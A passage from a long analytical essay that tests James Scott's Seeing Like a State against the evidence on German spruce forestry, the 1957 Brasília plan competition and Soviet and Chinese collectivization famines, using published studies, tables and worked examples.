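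The small groups of Douglas fir were a safeguard of the kind Scott recommends, and they failed because of how fast-growing trees interacted with slower-growing neighbours. Plochmann cared about whether a species suited the site and the trees around it. Even in the passages Scott uses, Plochmann ties the weakness of planted trees to the combination of growing in pure stands and growing outside their natural habitat.

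### What the measurements show

The first serious measurements of the decline came from Saxony, where the forester Eilhard Wiedemann reported in 1923 that second- and third-rotation spruce was growing poorly over significant areas of the state forests at middle and low altitudes. (A rotation is one cycle from planting to felling.) Later investigators blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive management in general, according to Evans's review in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*. Evans concludes that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on sites that didn't suit it. This fits the altitudes Wiedemann reported, since spruce is suited to cool mountains.

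In *Evidence of productivity changes*, a later review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Evans writes that subsequent investigations in Germany "have not confirmed an extensive problem". He adds that the older data probably exaggerate decline, because researchers mostly compared rotations in places where someone was already worried. Evans, a plantation specialist, wrote both reviews, so they aren't independent opinions.

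Outside Germany, the results of replanting the same species depend heavily on what happens to the soil between crops:

| Plantations | Change between rotations | What Evans connects with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiata pine, South Australia | Second crop about 30 per cent below the first | Burning and clearing removed organic matter, and grass invaded |
| Chinese fir, southern China | About 10 per cent lower in the second crop, then up to 40 per cent lower again | Removal of whole trees and nearly all organic matter |
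| Patula pine, Swaziland, granite soils | Third crop 11 per cent above the second | Foresters left branches and debris on the ground |
| Patula pine, Swaziland, phosphate-poor soils | Second crop below the first, with no further fall in the third | Slow-weathering rock |

The South Australians changed their methods and used better planting stock, and their later crops now outgrow the first. The Swazi plantations are as uniform as any forest in the world, so monoculture alone doesn't cause decline within three rotations. But those rotations last only 15 to 17 years, so three together are shorter than one German crop of spruce.

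Long-term studies of spruce have mostly found rising growth. On permanent plots in south-western Sweden, the second generation produced on average 40 per cent more wood in its first forty years than the first generation had. In southern Bavaria, the site class of spruce stands, the unit Plochmann used, improved between 1920 and 1995. These findings are hard to reconcile with a general and continuing loss of 20 to 30 per cent.

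They don't prove that pure spruce is harmless to soil, because other things changed as well. Rain now carries far more nitrogen from traffic, industry and farming, which fertilizes the trees, and the air contains more carbon dioxide. FAO lists both changes, along with better planting stock and the end of litter raking. Villagers used to rake up needles and leaves, typically as bedding for animals, which removed nutrients from the forest. Some of the damage to German soils may therefore have come from this customary use of the woods, and the trees benefited when it stopped.

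Growth figures also describe only the trees that are still standing. Spiecker's *Growth dynamics in a changing environment* reports that heat and low rainfall during the growing season make Norway spruce grow more slowly and die more often. In the dry summer of 2003, large pure stands in the Ore Mountains on the Czech–German border proved vulnerable to bark beetles. Drought since 2018 has caused heavy losses across Germany and left large areas to be replanted. Spruce forests have been among the central European forest types hit hardest by wind and beetles. Such losses can make spruce a worse investment than it was a century ago, even where it grows faster.

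A fair comparison of pure and mixed stands has to account for both growth and risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pure spruce stand yields 120 units of wood at harvest and a mixed stand yields 100. If storms and beetles destroy 25% of the pure stands before harvest but only 5% of the mixed ones, and nobody can sell the fallen wood, the average yields are 90 and 95. If the pure stands lost only 10%, they would average 108 and outperform the mixed ones. The result depends on the rate of loss, which has risen as the climate has changed and is not included in a table of growth by age.

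### Whether *Waldsterben* is the right word

Scott writes that the term *Waldsterben* ("forest death") entered the German vocabulary to describe the worst cases of this decline. He cites no source, and the claim is misleading. West Germans took up the word in the early 1980s, when they feared that air pollution was killing their forests, including many that foresters had not replanted with unsuitable species.

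Pollution damage was a different problem with a different remedy, so Evans leaves dieback from pollution out of his survey of falling yields. *Spatial and temporal patterns of ground vegetation dominants in mountain spruce forests* (Chumanová-Vávrová, Cudlín and Cudlín, 2015) tracks the plants on the forest floor in the Giant Mountains of the Czech Republic, where spruce grows naturally, as spruce damaged by sulphur declined and then recovered.

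The two problems can overlap on one site, since acid rain and acid humus both strip nutrients from the soil, and air pollution was already one of the suspected causes of decline in Saxony in the 1920s. But Cotta's tables did not cause the forest deaths of the 1980s. The damage linked to those tables is more accurately called "second-rotation decline."

### Would Germany have been better off without it?

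The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books, complained that Scott is "infuriatingly (and characteristically) coy" on this question. The complaint is fair, because Scott calls the new forests a resounding success in the short run and describes their later troubles, but never weighs the early gains against the later losses.

Plochmann's figure compares the later spruce with the first spruce, so it can't show whether either yielded more timber than the old forest. If the second crop yielded 20 per cent less than the first, it still yielded more than the old forest as long as the first crop had outgrown that forest by more than 25 per cent. For a loss of 30 per cent, the threshold is about 43 per cent. Scott doesn't give the yield of the old forest, and much of it was badly overcut by the 1760s. It seems unlikely that Germany would have produced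 more timber by carrying on as before.

Scott, however, calls the spruce forest a disaster for the peasants, who lost grazing, food and medicines that never appeared in the accounts. Foresters could also have applied scientific methods to mixed woods, which can be measured, planned and replanted, though less conveniently. The stronger criticism of the German foresters is that they took the good first crop as a reason to stop trying mixtures.

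### What foresters knew, and when

In 1800 little was known about how one crop of spruce affected the next. The new foresters had not yet grown even one full crop by their own methods. Local knowledge would not have helped much, because villagers knew the old forest well but had no more experience than Cotta of a second planting of spruce on former beech land. This makes forestry an odd parable for a book about practical experience. Learning in forestry is very slow. Plochmann told Maunder and Mason that German foresters needed about a hundred years to discover which seed to use for Douglas fir. The realistic precaution in 1800 would have been to keep some mixed stands in every district for comparison.

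By the end of the nineteenth century, German foresters had been warned about pure stands. Lowood dates the resistance to this period, after storms, pests and other natural damage had struck such stands, and names Karl Gayer, who called on foresters to go back to nature and its diversity of species. This is the earliest warning that either Lowood or Scott records. Wiedemann's measurements followed in 1923. Yet in 1969, Plochmann still described a German forest that was about 70 per cent conifers, mostly on rotations of 80 to 120 years. Some of these conifers were inherited from earlier planting, since a forest can't be replaced in a decade. The rest seem to reflect decisions to overrule the warnings. Those decisions were not always foolish, because spruce paid well and the damage was uncertain.

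Officials knew about the villagers' rights to grazing and acorns, which had long made it hard to say where the forest began, and they overruled these uses from the start. Scott reports that the historian Ramachandra Guha told him "ignore" was too weak a word, since the state usually tried to control or abolish such practices. The clearest case comes from British India. In 1868 Dietrich Brandis, the German head of the colony's forests, proposed community forests alongside the state's timber forests, and the British administrators vetoed the community forests.

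Omission is hardest to find, but there is one possible case. In 1938 the German forester Franz Heske told American readers that a century of systematic management had produced forests "with steadily increasing yields", and offered the result as an example to the world. The passage, which Lowood quotes, appeared fifteen years after Wiedemann's report but does not mention the ailing spruce in Saxony. Heske's readers could not inspect the German forests, and this was the information they most needed if they meant to copy them. But he was hardly their only source. American forestry schools had followed German-style teaching for decades, and nothing in Lowood's or Scott's account suggests that a paragraph on Saxony would have changed what Americans planted.

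## Brasília and the planned modernist city

The plan for Brasília is much better documented than the German forest plans, for which few records show what officials read before approving them. The winning entry in the 1957 competition for Brazil's new capital survives complete, along with detailed accounts of its rivals and the jury's reasons for preferring it. Scott considers the city the closest anyone has come to carrying out a high-modernist plan. He takes most of his facts from *The Modernist City* (1989) by the anthropologist James Holston, who did fieldwork there in the early 1980s.

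### What Costa submitted

President Juscelino Kubitschek had promised to move the capital from Rio de Janeiro to Brazil's thinly settled central plateau. A state company called Novacap ran the competition for the new city's layout. The 2018 edition of Lúcio Costa's winning entry, *Relatório do Plano Piloto de Brasília*, includes the competition rules. Entrants had to submit only a plan of the main sectors and roads, at a scale of 1:25,000, and a report justifying it. If they had the means, they could add a land-use map of the whole Federal District, calculations for water, power and transport, a construction timetable and a scheme to provide work for everyone. Novacap later told them to plan for at most 500,000 inhabitants.

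Costa, already Brazil's leading modern architect, sent a hand-drawn plan and a 24-page report that included seven pages of sketches, according to *O Concurso de Brasília* (Braga, 1999), a study of the seven prize-winning entries. Time's *Kubitschek's Brasilia* soon understated the entry's length, telling American readers that Costa had "sketched on five sheets of paper".

The report has 23 numbered points. In the first, Costa draws two axes crossing at right angles, the gesture of someone taking possession of a place. He then bends one axis to suit the terrain. He puts the government along the straight axis and most of the housing along the curved one, which is also a motorway. He settles some details that could have waited for years. The cemeteries go at the ends of the residential axis so that funerals won't cross the centre, and each residential block gets its own predominant species of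 tree. But he gives no population figure, density, cost, timetable or estimate of water supply. Costa defended these omissions by saying that the new city would be the cause of regional planning, not its result, and that a summary would be enough if the idea was sound.

Other teams supplied the missing studies. Jorge Wilheim's report ran to 230 pages and won nothing. The Roberto brothers, who shared the third and fourth prizes, and a team led by Carlos Cascaldi and João Vilanova Artigas, who shared the fifth, did much of what the rules had made optional:

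| | Costa | Roberto brothers | Cascaldi's team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 24 pages and a plan | 30 drawn boards and a report | More than 100 pages and 19 boards |
| Population | None given | 504,000 in the city, 630,000 in the District | 550,000 in the city by 1978 |
| Residents per hectare | None given | 142 | 50 |
| Farming | Garden strips behind the housing | Detailed regional plan | Farm zones matched to soils |
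| Housing for the builders | General duty to house everyone | No particular emphasis | Permanent district for 42,000 people |

Cascaldi's team noticed that the builders, unlike every other group, would be most numerous at the start, when there was no city to live in. The team expected that of 30,000 builders, 5,000 would stay in construction, 22,500 would find other manual work in the District and only 2,500 would leave. They therefore proposed building a permanent district for these workers and their families before anything else. Otherwise, they warned, a parallel city would appear and probably be permanent. They also wanted Novacap to limit the pace of construction so that it needed no more workers than the District could house and later employ. *The Competition for Brasilia's Pilot Plan* (Tavares, 2010) describes theirs as the only entry that dealt emphatically with housing for the builders.

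### Why the jury preferred the short entry

The jury began work on 12 March 1957 and cut the 26 entries to ten the same day. Its three foreign members, the British planner William Holford, the French planner André Sive and the American architect Stamo Papadaki, then deliberated alone and had a report ready by the morning of the 15th. Paulo Antunes Ribeiro, who represented the Institute of Architects, objected that nobody could judge such work in two and a half days. He proposed that about ten of the teams form a joint commission to plan the city, but the other members outvoted him.

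Newspapers suspected that the competition was rigged because Oscar Niemeyer, who sat on the jury for Novacap and was to design the main buildings, was close to Costa. According to Braga, most critics changed their minds once they saw the entries on public display, though Marcelo Roberto, one of the brothers, did not. Friendship may have played a part, but the jurors gave reasons consistent with their choice. They had decided to judge ideas rather than details, and Holford argued that no team could produce reliable social and economic data or exact costs at that stage. Sive wrote that, in his experience, people always understood good projects at a glance. Papadaki wanted a city that a visitor could recognize as a whole from both an aeroplane and the ground. Miranda (2007) quotes Holford's later recollection that Costa's report said everything essential without an unnecessary word.

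Under these criteria, an entrant lost nothing by leaving out a population forecast. A long study could even hurt an entry, since the jury complained that many were overdeveloped. The jury rewarded the Roberto brothers for their regional and economic research, but with a lower prize.

The jury criticized Costa's plan for leaving too much land between the government buildings and the lake, placing the airport too close and not using the peninsulas for housing. It also criticized him for not specifying the regional roads, especially those to possible satellite towns. The jury thus expected satellite towns, and it listed as an advantage of the plan that the city would spread to them and to the peninsulas only after 20 years. None of Costa's 23 points contains such a schedule, so the jurors seem to have filled a gap in the description with a reassuring assumption of their own.

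### A city without street corners

Costa grouped most homes in superblocks, each a large square framed by a wide belt of trees. Each superblock contains a primary school and apartment buildings of up to about six storeys, raised on pillars. Four superblocks share a church, secondary schools, a cinema and shops. Banks, offices, embassies, ministries and entertainment each have their own sector. Drivers can reach nearly all of these without passing through an intersection, while pedestrians have separate paths.

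The design therefore has almost none of the ordinary street corners where people in other Brazilian cities run into each other. Costa did want a lively place for people to gather, and he planned an entertainment centre that would mix Piccadilly Circus, Times Square and the Champs-Élysées, with alleys like those of old Rio. But he put it all in one place, above the bus station, and expected residents to go there.

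Holston found that early residents used the word *brasilite*, or "Brasília-itis", for the effects of daily life without the conversations and small encounters of the street. He also found that they had altered the design. Costa had designed the local shops with their windows facing the green belts, where only pedestrians go, and the parking at the back. But customers came from the road, so shopkeepers turned the backs of their shops into fronts and in effect rebuilt a shopping street. Many senior officials left the superblocks for private houses across the lake.

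Some of this discontent would have appeared in any new town with young trees and residents who had just left Rio. Holston's interviews can't separate the effects of the layout from those of newness. What happened to the shops is better evidence, because residents and shopkeepers went to some trouble to undo one feature of the plan.

### The people who built it

According to Holston, the government expected the builders to go home when they had finished. About 60,000 came, twice the number Cascaldi's team had used in its estimates. The apartments in the core were meant for officials, and the builders lived in camps or put up shacks on land they had no right to. After squatters organized and protested, Novacap founded the first satellite town, Taguatinga, in 1958, nearly two years before Brasília's inauguration. The jury had expected such towns after 20 years.

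Scott writes that by 1980 three quarters of the population lived in settlements that nobody had anticipated, while the planned city held less than half of its projected 557,000. The imbalance has grown since then:

| | Federal District | Planned core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | About 140,000 | Roughly half |
| 1980 | About 1.2 million | About a quarter |
| Mid-2020s | About 3 million | Somewhat over 200,000, or about 7 per cent |

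The jury mentioned satellite towns and Cascaldi's team predicted how one would start, so the phrase "nobody had anticipated" is too strong. Novacap also soon drew up plans for schools, clinics and food supply in the new settlements. In his seventeenth point, Costa warned against letting shanties spread and wrote that Novacap must provide "decent and economic accommodation for the entire population". But he gave no site, number or date, so nobody could check whether the plan had room for the people who would need housing first.

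### Jacobs's four conditions

The year after Brasília's inauguration, the New York writer Jane Jacobs published *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), which explains why separating functions might empty the streets. She argued that a lively district needs four things:

- a mixture of main uses, so that people come for different reasons and at different hours;
- short blocks, so that their routes cross;
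- buildings of varied age, so that some rents are low;
- enough people living and working close together.

She insisted that a district needs all four because the effect of each depends on the others. For example, whether a park is pleasant depends partly on its design and partly on who is nearby at each hour, which depends on the surrounding homes, offices and shops.

A hypothetical café needs 150 customers a day to pay the rent in a new building. On a mixed street, it gets 90 office workers at midday and 80 residents in the evening, and the total of 170 keeps it open. If a planner moves the offices to one sector and the homes to another, a café near the offices would have 90 customers and a café near the homes would have 80, so both would close. The city would still have the same homes, offices and people, so a table of floor areas would be the same under either plan.

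Both cafés would survive in old buildings if low rents meant that each needed only 75 customers. They would also survive in new buildings if twice as many people lived and worked in each sector. So one of Jacobs's conditions can, to some extent, make up for the lack of another. This makes her claim that all four are indispensable harder to believe than her claim that they interact.

Researchers couldn't easily test any of this until they had a cheap way to measure how lively a district was. In *The Death and Life of Great Italian Cities*, De Nadai and colleagues (2016) used mobile phone records to measure activity in Bologna, Florence, Milan, Palermo, Rome and Turin. They compared this activity with measures of the four conditions built from map data, and concluded that all four hold for Italian cities. Their paper also describes a test in Seoul that relied on costly surveys and found that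 mixed uses, old buildings and density all contributed to urban life. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), a review, says the Italian study confirmed Jacobs's ideas. It also cites work in London that used Twitter and public transport data to find the most "vibrant" areas.

The studies make it hard to argue that Jacobs was merely generalizing from her own street in Greenwich Village, but they don't confirm her claims. Shops and offices move to busy districts as well as making them busy, so causation could run in either direction. Phone activity shows that people are present, but Jacobs also cared whether they knew and watched out for one another. All six cities grew over centuries, so they offer little direct evidence about a modernist capital. And even if all four conditions go with more activity, that doesn't show that a district with only three fails. Testing that would require comparing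 districts that have three of the conditions with similar districts that have all four.

### In what sense Brasília failed

Brasília works as a capital. Novacap got it ready for inauguration little more than three years after the competition, and the government has stayed. The Federal District has the highest income per person of any Brazilian state or district and the highest score on the human development index. UNESCO put the planned city on its World Heritage list in 1987. The superblocks have schools, shade and little through traffic, and their apartments are expensive, which suggests that many people want to live there.

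None of these facts is conclusive. Federal salaries would have enriched any city that became the capital, and the averages combine well-paid officials in the core with much poorer people in the satellite towns. High prices partly reflect the shortage of apartments near the ministries. More than nine in ten residents live outside the superblocks, so the satisfaction of those inside them doesn't show what most residents think.

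The plan failed by two of its own standards. Costa had said grouping the superblocks in fours would bring social classes together to some degree and avoid "undue and undesirable class distinctions", and that everyone would have decent housing, but most poor residents ended up many kilometres from the centre. He had also wanted a cosmopolitan entertainment centre, but when he visited the bus station one evening in 1987, he found it full of people from the satellite towns, who had made the place their own. Costa said they were right and he had been wrong, and that the reality was bigger and more beautiful than his dream.

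The harm in Brasília was far less severe than the famines in Scott's other cases. Brazil in 1957 had an elected president, a working congress and newspapers that attacked the competition within days. Squatters could protest and win a town. Scott's theory predicts a milder outcome where civil society is strong enough to resist, and Brasília's early years fit that prediction, although the army took power in 1964 and governed the city for two decades.

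### Grids that left the uses open

Manhattan and Barcelona show that a simple plan need not produce empty streets. In 1811 three commissioners planned a grid of numbered streets for most of Manhattan, much of it still farmland. Half a century later the engineer Ildefons Cerdà planned Barcelona's extension as square blocks, about 113 metres on each side, with the corners cut off. A stranger can find an address in either grid as easily as in Brasília, and both districts have some of the busiest streets in the world.

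The plans for Manhattan and Barcelona fixed the streets and left most decisions about use to the owners. A landlord could put a shop under an apartment or turn a house into a workshop, and the next landlord could change it again. In Barcelona, Cerdà had wanted buildings on only two or three sides of each block and gardens in the middle. Owners built on all four sides and filled in many of the gardens. His plan survived these changes because the streets still worked. The grids had faults too, and Jacobs complained that some of Manhattan's blocks were far too long.

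A plan can safely leave out land uses if other people are free to decide them later, as comparisons of planned and unplanned neighbourhoods in Tanzanian cities also suggest. In Brasília, Costa assigned nearly every use to a sector, and Novacap controlled the land, so people whose housing the plan left out could house themselves only by squatting.

### What a fuller entry would have told the jury

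A longer report from Costa would not have given a useful population forecast. The Roberto brothers made the most careful attempt. They planned seven circular towns of 72,000 people each and allowed for up to seven more, which gave the District an upper limit of 1.26 million. They thought this would be enough for at least fifty years and possibly a century, and they expected disorder if the population went beyond it. The District passed that number in the 1980s and now has more than twice as many people. The scale of this growth was unknown when the plans were written, and Holford had a point when he distrusted precise figures at such an early stage.

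The effect of leaving out density is harder to judge. A critic in the press, probably Marcelo Roberto, calculated that Costa's housing would hold more than 500 people per hectare, and complained that Costa had omitted the figure and the jury hadn't remarked on it. That is over three times the Roberto brothers' density and ten times that of Cascaldi's team. Including the figure might have started an argument, but it probably wouldn't have changed the vote. Sive had noticed that Costa's plan was the most concentrated and admired it for that.

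Costa's plan made the loss of street life plain. He wrote that he was eliminating intersections and turning the shops away from the road, and the jury praised the result. The jury had no reason to worry, since Jacobs's book was still four years away. It also had no conventional city of mixed streets to choose instead. Tavares finds that all the competitors separated the city's functions, although the Roberto brothers put offices, shops and theatres within a fifteen-minute walk of every home in each town.

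The builders' housing is the only omission that might have been decisive, and even here the jury had the warning from Cascaldi's team and gave their entry a prize. One juror, apparently Sive, said he had studied some of the detailed reports night after night, though he didn't say which. Under the competition rules, Novacap owned every prize-winning entry and could use it as it liked, so it could have built Costa's city and the builders' district together. Its decision not to seems to have had more to do with its priorities, or with nobody having read the relevant pages, than with the brevity of Costa's report.

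A fuller entry might still have helped by stating where the builders would live in the first year. If the rules had required this of each team, Costa would have had to name a place or admit that he had none, and the jury would have found it harder to assume that satellite towns were 20 years away.

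## Collectivized agriculture in the Soviet Union and China

Soviet and Chinese peasants had far fewer ways to correct a plan for their land than the squatters outside Brasília, who won a town by protesting. Millions of peasants died in the famines that followed collectivization. Economists have since used archives, censuses and weather records to work out where people died and why. Their findings help show how much of the disaster came from planners' ignorance of farming and how much from their readiness to take grain from hungry people.

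### A wheat farm planned in Chicago

In December 1928, three Americans, M. L. Wilson, Harold Ware and Guy Riggin, spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a Soviet wheat farm on some 500,000 acres of unploughed land. Wilson, a Montana agricultural economist, told a friend it would be the largest mechanized wheat farm in the world. They specified the farm's layout, labour force, machinery and crop rotations, and a schedule that fitted every task to the next.

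Scott, drawing on the historian Deborah Fitzgerald, takes the hotel room as a sign that the three men saw farming as a set of technical relationships that would hold anywhere. From Chicago they could not inspect the farm's soils and roads, or judge the skills and habits of the people who would work there. One of them, Ware, did have extensive experience in the Soviet Union.

The farm, Verblud, was near Rostov-on-Don in southern Russia and had 375,000 acres for wheat. It grew large quantities in its early years, but Scott calls it an abject economic failure. He blames its particular combination of soils, weather, machinery, roads, politics and work habits, but says the detailed reasons matter less for his purposes, which leaves a gap in one of his best anecdotes. His list mixes things a visitor could have checked, such as the roads, with things nobody could have known in 1928, such as the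 next few years' weather.

The planners also had a warning in Thomas Campbell's 95,000-acre wheat and flax farm in Montana, which he started in 1918 on flat virgin land that suited machines about as well as any land could. The financier J. P. Morgan helped him raise $2 million. A drought came in the second year, the government ended its price support in the third, and Morgan lost $1 million. Campbell also struggled with uneven soils and with finding skilled workers who needed little supervision. Soviet experts touring American farms nearly always visited both Campbell and Wilson, and were so impressed that they offered Campbell a million acres.

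According to Fitzgerald, American agronomists saw the giant Soviet farms as experiment stations for ideas that were too costly or too unpopular to try at home. The Soviet leadership ordered total collectivization in late 1929, about a year after the meeting in Chicago, which was too early to have learned much from the Verblud farm.

### Making grain easier to collect

Verblud was a state farm on empty land, but peasants in traditional communes still worked about 95 per cent of the Soviet Union's sown area in 1927. Officials knew little about what these peasants grew. During the revolution, villagers had seized the estates and shared out the land, which made the old records useless. The communes kept their own records for allotting land and scheduling grazing but didn't show them to officials. The communes had long understated their land to keep taxes down, so the 1917 census missed about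 15 per cent of Russia's arable land.

The revolution removed the state's easiest source of grain. Before 1917, landlords and large peasant farms had grown nearly three quarters of the grain that reached the market. The smallholders who replaced them ate more of their own harvest. From 1928 the government paid only a fifth of the market price for the grain it demanded, and peasants resisted. Scott reports that scholars who disagree on most other points accept that the government collectivized agriculture mainly to secure this grain.

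Before collectivization, a collector visiting a village of 100 households had to find out what each family had harvested, eaten, sold and hidden. Afterward, he dealt with one farm, one harvest and one quota. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 per cent of Soviet rural households belonged to collective farms.

Collectivization made it much easier for the state to take grain but did little to improve planners' knowledge of the harvest. They set quotas by starting from what the state needed and a usually unreliable estimate of the harvest, then dividing the total among regions, districts and farms. A farm that met its quota could expect a larger one next time, so its managers had good reason to understate how much grain they had.

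Some planners did not try to learn about the land. In March 1930 an official in the Urals complained to Moscow that twelve agronomists had spent twenty days writing a production plan for a commune that did not exist, without once going into the fields. At Velikie Luki in western Russia, planners divided an unwieldy 80,000-hectare farm into 32 squares of 2,500 hectares each, ignoring villages, rivers and swamps. Such grids rarely lasted. Most collective farms ended up with roughly the land of the old village commune, so many peasants kept working fields they knew.

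### Knowledge lost with the old farms

Under collectivization, peasants lost the power to act on what they knew. One collective farm was ordered to plough up the meadows that fed its livestock. Another received a sowing plan that listed private plots and quicksand as hay fields, doubling their area on paper. Peasants made these complaints in 1936 and 1937, when the government briefly encouraged them to criticize farm officials so that it could identify "wreckers". They had reason to exaggerate, but anyone could have checked the claim about quicksand.

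Collectivization let officials rather than households decide when to sow and harvest, and it made farms depend on the state for tractors and seed. When rye ripened early, a family could start cutting the next morning, but a collective farm might have to wait for a machine. The Soviet government had also exiled about two million peasants as kulaks, its term for rich peasants and, in practice, for anyone who resisted. They were often the more productive farmers, and the farms lost their knowledge of the fields.

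The loss of animals is better documented. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of horses fell by 42 per cent and the number of cattle by 40 per cent between 1929 and 1932. Peasants slaughtered and ate animals they were about to lose, and neglected many that the collectives took over. The slaughter made a bad harvest more likely, because horses had pulled the ploughs and manure had fertilized the fields. It also removed the usual protection against a bad harvest, because families had traditionally eaten their livestock when crops failed.

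However, peasants killed their animals because they no longer owned them, not because they had lost the skill to care for them. Scott's comparison of wheat and raspberries has a similar problem. Collective farms grew wheat and other major grains fairly successfully, but most of the country's fruit, vegetables, eggs and milk came from tiny private plots. Scott points out that wheat needs little care between sowing and harvest and tolerates rough handling, while raspberries need a particular soil, yearly pruning, several pickings and very quick transport. If local skill matters, collective farms should do better with crops like wheat than with crops like raspberries. But families also kept or sold what they grew on their own plots, so they would have worked harder there even if skill had made no difference.

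In *The Soviet Great Famine, 1931--33*, Markevich, Naumenko and colleagues linked more zealous collectivization in Ukrainian areas to lower grain productivity, and concluded that bad weather was not an important cause of the famine. This makes collectivization a likely reason for the poor harvests, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from orders given in ignorance, because exiling farmers, losing horses and relying on unwilling workers would also reduce a harvest.

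### Why Ukraine starved

Estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 range from 5 to 10.8 million, and the most cited figure is 7 million. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million people died in Ukraine. To find out whether there had been enough food, Markevich and colleagues first had to correct the harvest statistics, which officials had inflated. The state had physically counted the grain it took, and a secret report by Gosplan, the planning agency, gave this grain as a share of the harvest. Dividing the grain taken by this share gives the total harvest. The method assumes that the share changed because harvests changed, not because collectors became better at finding grain.

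| Ukraine, million tons | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grain harvest | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Taken by the state | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Left in the countryside | 15.5 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Share taken | 33% | 43% | 46% |

(Scott writes that the state took about 63 per cent of the entire Soviet harvest in 1931. That is hard to reconcile with 43 per cent in Ukraine, one of the two regions on which the state relied most for grain.)

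By Soviet guidelines, a person needed about 0.78 kilograms of grain a day. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had roughly 30 per cent less than that. If the state had taken nothing from them, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in Ukraine would have had 0.79. Losses in storage and transport, typically around 5 per cent, would have brought that below the guideline, but the guideline allowed for heavy labour, so people could have survived on less. The other Soviet republics produced about a kilogram per person a day without any Ukrainian grain.

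Markevich and colleagues then compared death rates across nineteen provinces of Ukraine, Russia and Belarus, controlling for each province's usual death rate, grain production per person and urban share of the population. By their estimate, an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in the famine than an equally productive province with no Ukrainians. The normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. Grain production had no clear effect on mortality. The state's share of the harvest was 18 percentage points higher in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians. The researchers calculate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 per cent lower if ethnic Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, and that bias in grain procurement explains roughly half of this effect.

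The pattern also appears among districts within the same province and among Ukrainians living outside Ukraine. It does not appear in the 1892 famine, under the tsars, so it is unlikely that Ukrainian villages were inherently more vulnerable. The exact percentages are less certain. No agency recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so the estimates rest on the make-up of each area's population. Ukraine is only one of the nineteen provinces, and Kazakhstan, where more than a million people died, is missing because its records are unreliable. The model accounts for only about 1.5 million excess deaths in Ukraine, well below the usual estimates.

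Historians still disagree about intent. Davies and Wheatcroft, who wrote the standard economic history, found no anti-Ukrainian bias and put more weight on the poor harvest. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine. But neither the harvest nor state procurement was enough to cause the famine alone, so no single percentage of it can be attributed to the harvest. If the 1932 harvest had been as large as the one in 1930, the state could have taken 7.7 million tons and left plenty. Rural Ukrainians would also have had enough to live on from the actual 1932 harvest if the state had taken nothing from the countryside.

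Part of the danger was visible in the First Five-Year Plan, published in 1928. Planners intended to leave an entirely Ukrainian province with 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than other provinces with the same production target, a difference of about a third of the food requirement. Even this smaller share would have been ample if the harvests had met the targets. A reader could have seen the risk by calculating what each province would have left if it grew half as much as planned.

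### Close planting and false harvests in China

China's Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong launched in late 1957 and 1958, combined rapid industrialization with a reorganization of farming. Peasants lost their land and private grain stores and ate in communal kitchens. Mao also promoted new farming techniques, including deep ploughing and close planting, which meant planting far more seedlings than usual in a field. Close planting drew heavily on the ideas of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who claimed that plants of the same species do not compete with one another.

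Rice plants in the same plot affect one another's yields because they share light, water and nutrients. Suppose a plot holds 100 plants, each yielding one unit, and every extra plant lowers the yield of each plant by 0.004 units. With 200 plants, each yields 0.6 units, for a total of 120. With 300 plants, each yields only 0.2 units, and the total falls to 60. An official who multiplied the number of plants by the normal yield would expect 300 units from that last plot. This is the same mistake as adding up the output of wells that share groundwater, although any experienced rice farmer could have pointed it out here. It is hard to say how much grain China lost to close planting, because officials introduced it in the same season as many other changes.

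Some local leaders in China faked record harvests by moving nearly ripe plants from several fields into one and inviting visitors to see it. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, cut the figure to 250 million the following year and eventually settled on about 200 million. A county that claimed twice its real harvest had to deliver grain based on that claim. When it couldn't, collectors often concluded that peasants were hiding the rest and searched for it. They might therefore treat a truthful report of empty stores as evidence of a crime.

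### Why productive provinces did worse

Collectors took too much grain partly because of false reports, but Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the procurement system could have produced a famine even with honest officials. They calculate that rural China as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation, so people must have died because some areas had far too little while others had enough. During the famine, unlike in other years, provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates.

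Their explanation depends on two features of the system. The government took a larger share from productive regions, and it set each region's quota in advance from past harvests and could not easily change it. A hypothetical pair of provinces shows what follows when planners aim to leave each person 200 kilograms of grain a year and harvests then fall by a fifth:

| Kilograms per person | Productive province | Poorer province |
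| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota set in advance | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Left to eat | 120 | 150 |

The productive province still grows more, but its people have less to eat. If officials had recalculated the quotas after the harvest, both provinces would have kept 200 kilograms, and the state would have collected less than half of what it expected.

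Meng and colleagues tested this with provincial data from the 1950s and 1960s. They used past harvests and growth to estimate what planners would have expected, and found that death rates rose with the gap between expected and actual production. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths to this mechanism. Because reported harvests were unreliable, they also estimated production from weather, land and population. Counties have no death records, so they used the 1990 census to count survivors born around the famine. Counties better suited to growing grain had fewer of these survivors, which supports the same conclusion.

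The main weakness is that Meng and colleagues constructed the expected harvests themselves, so their estimate depends on how closely their formula matches what officials expected. The estimate also leaves more than half of the deaths to be explained by other causes. One study they cite attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths to politically radical provincial leaders who took more grain.

### What the sparrows were worth

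The campaign against sparrows began with local knowledge. In 1955, while the government was drafting an agricultural plan, farmers told Mao that sparrows ate their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. The farmers were right about the grain, but they left out that sparrows also eat insects that damage crops, which biologists understood better.

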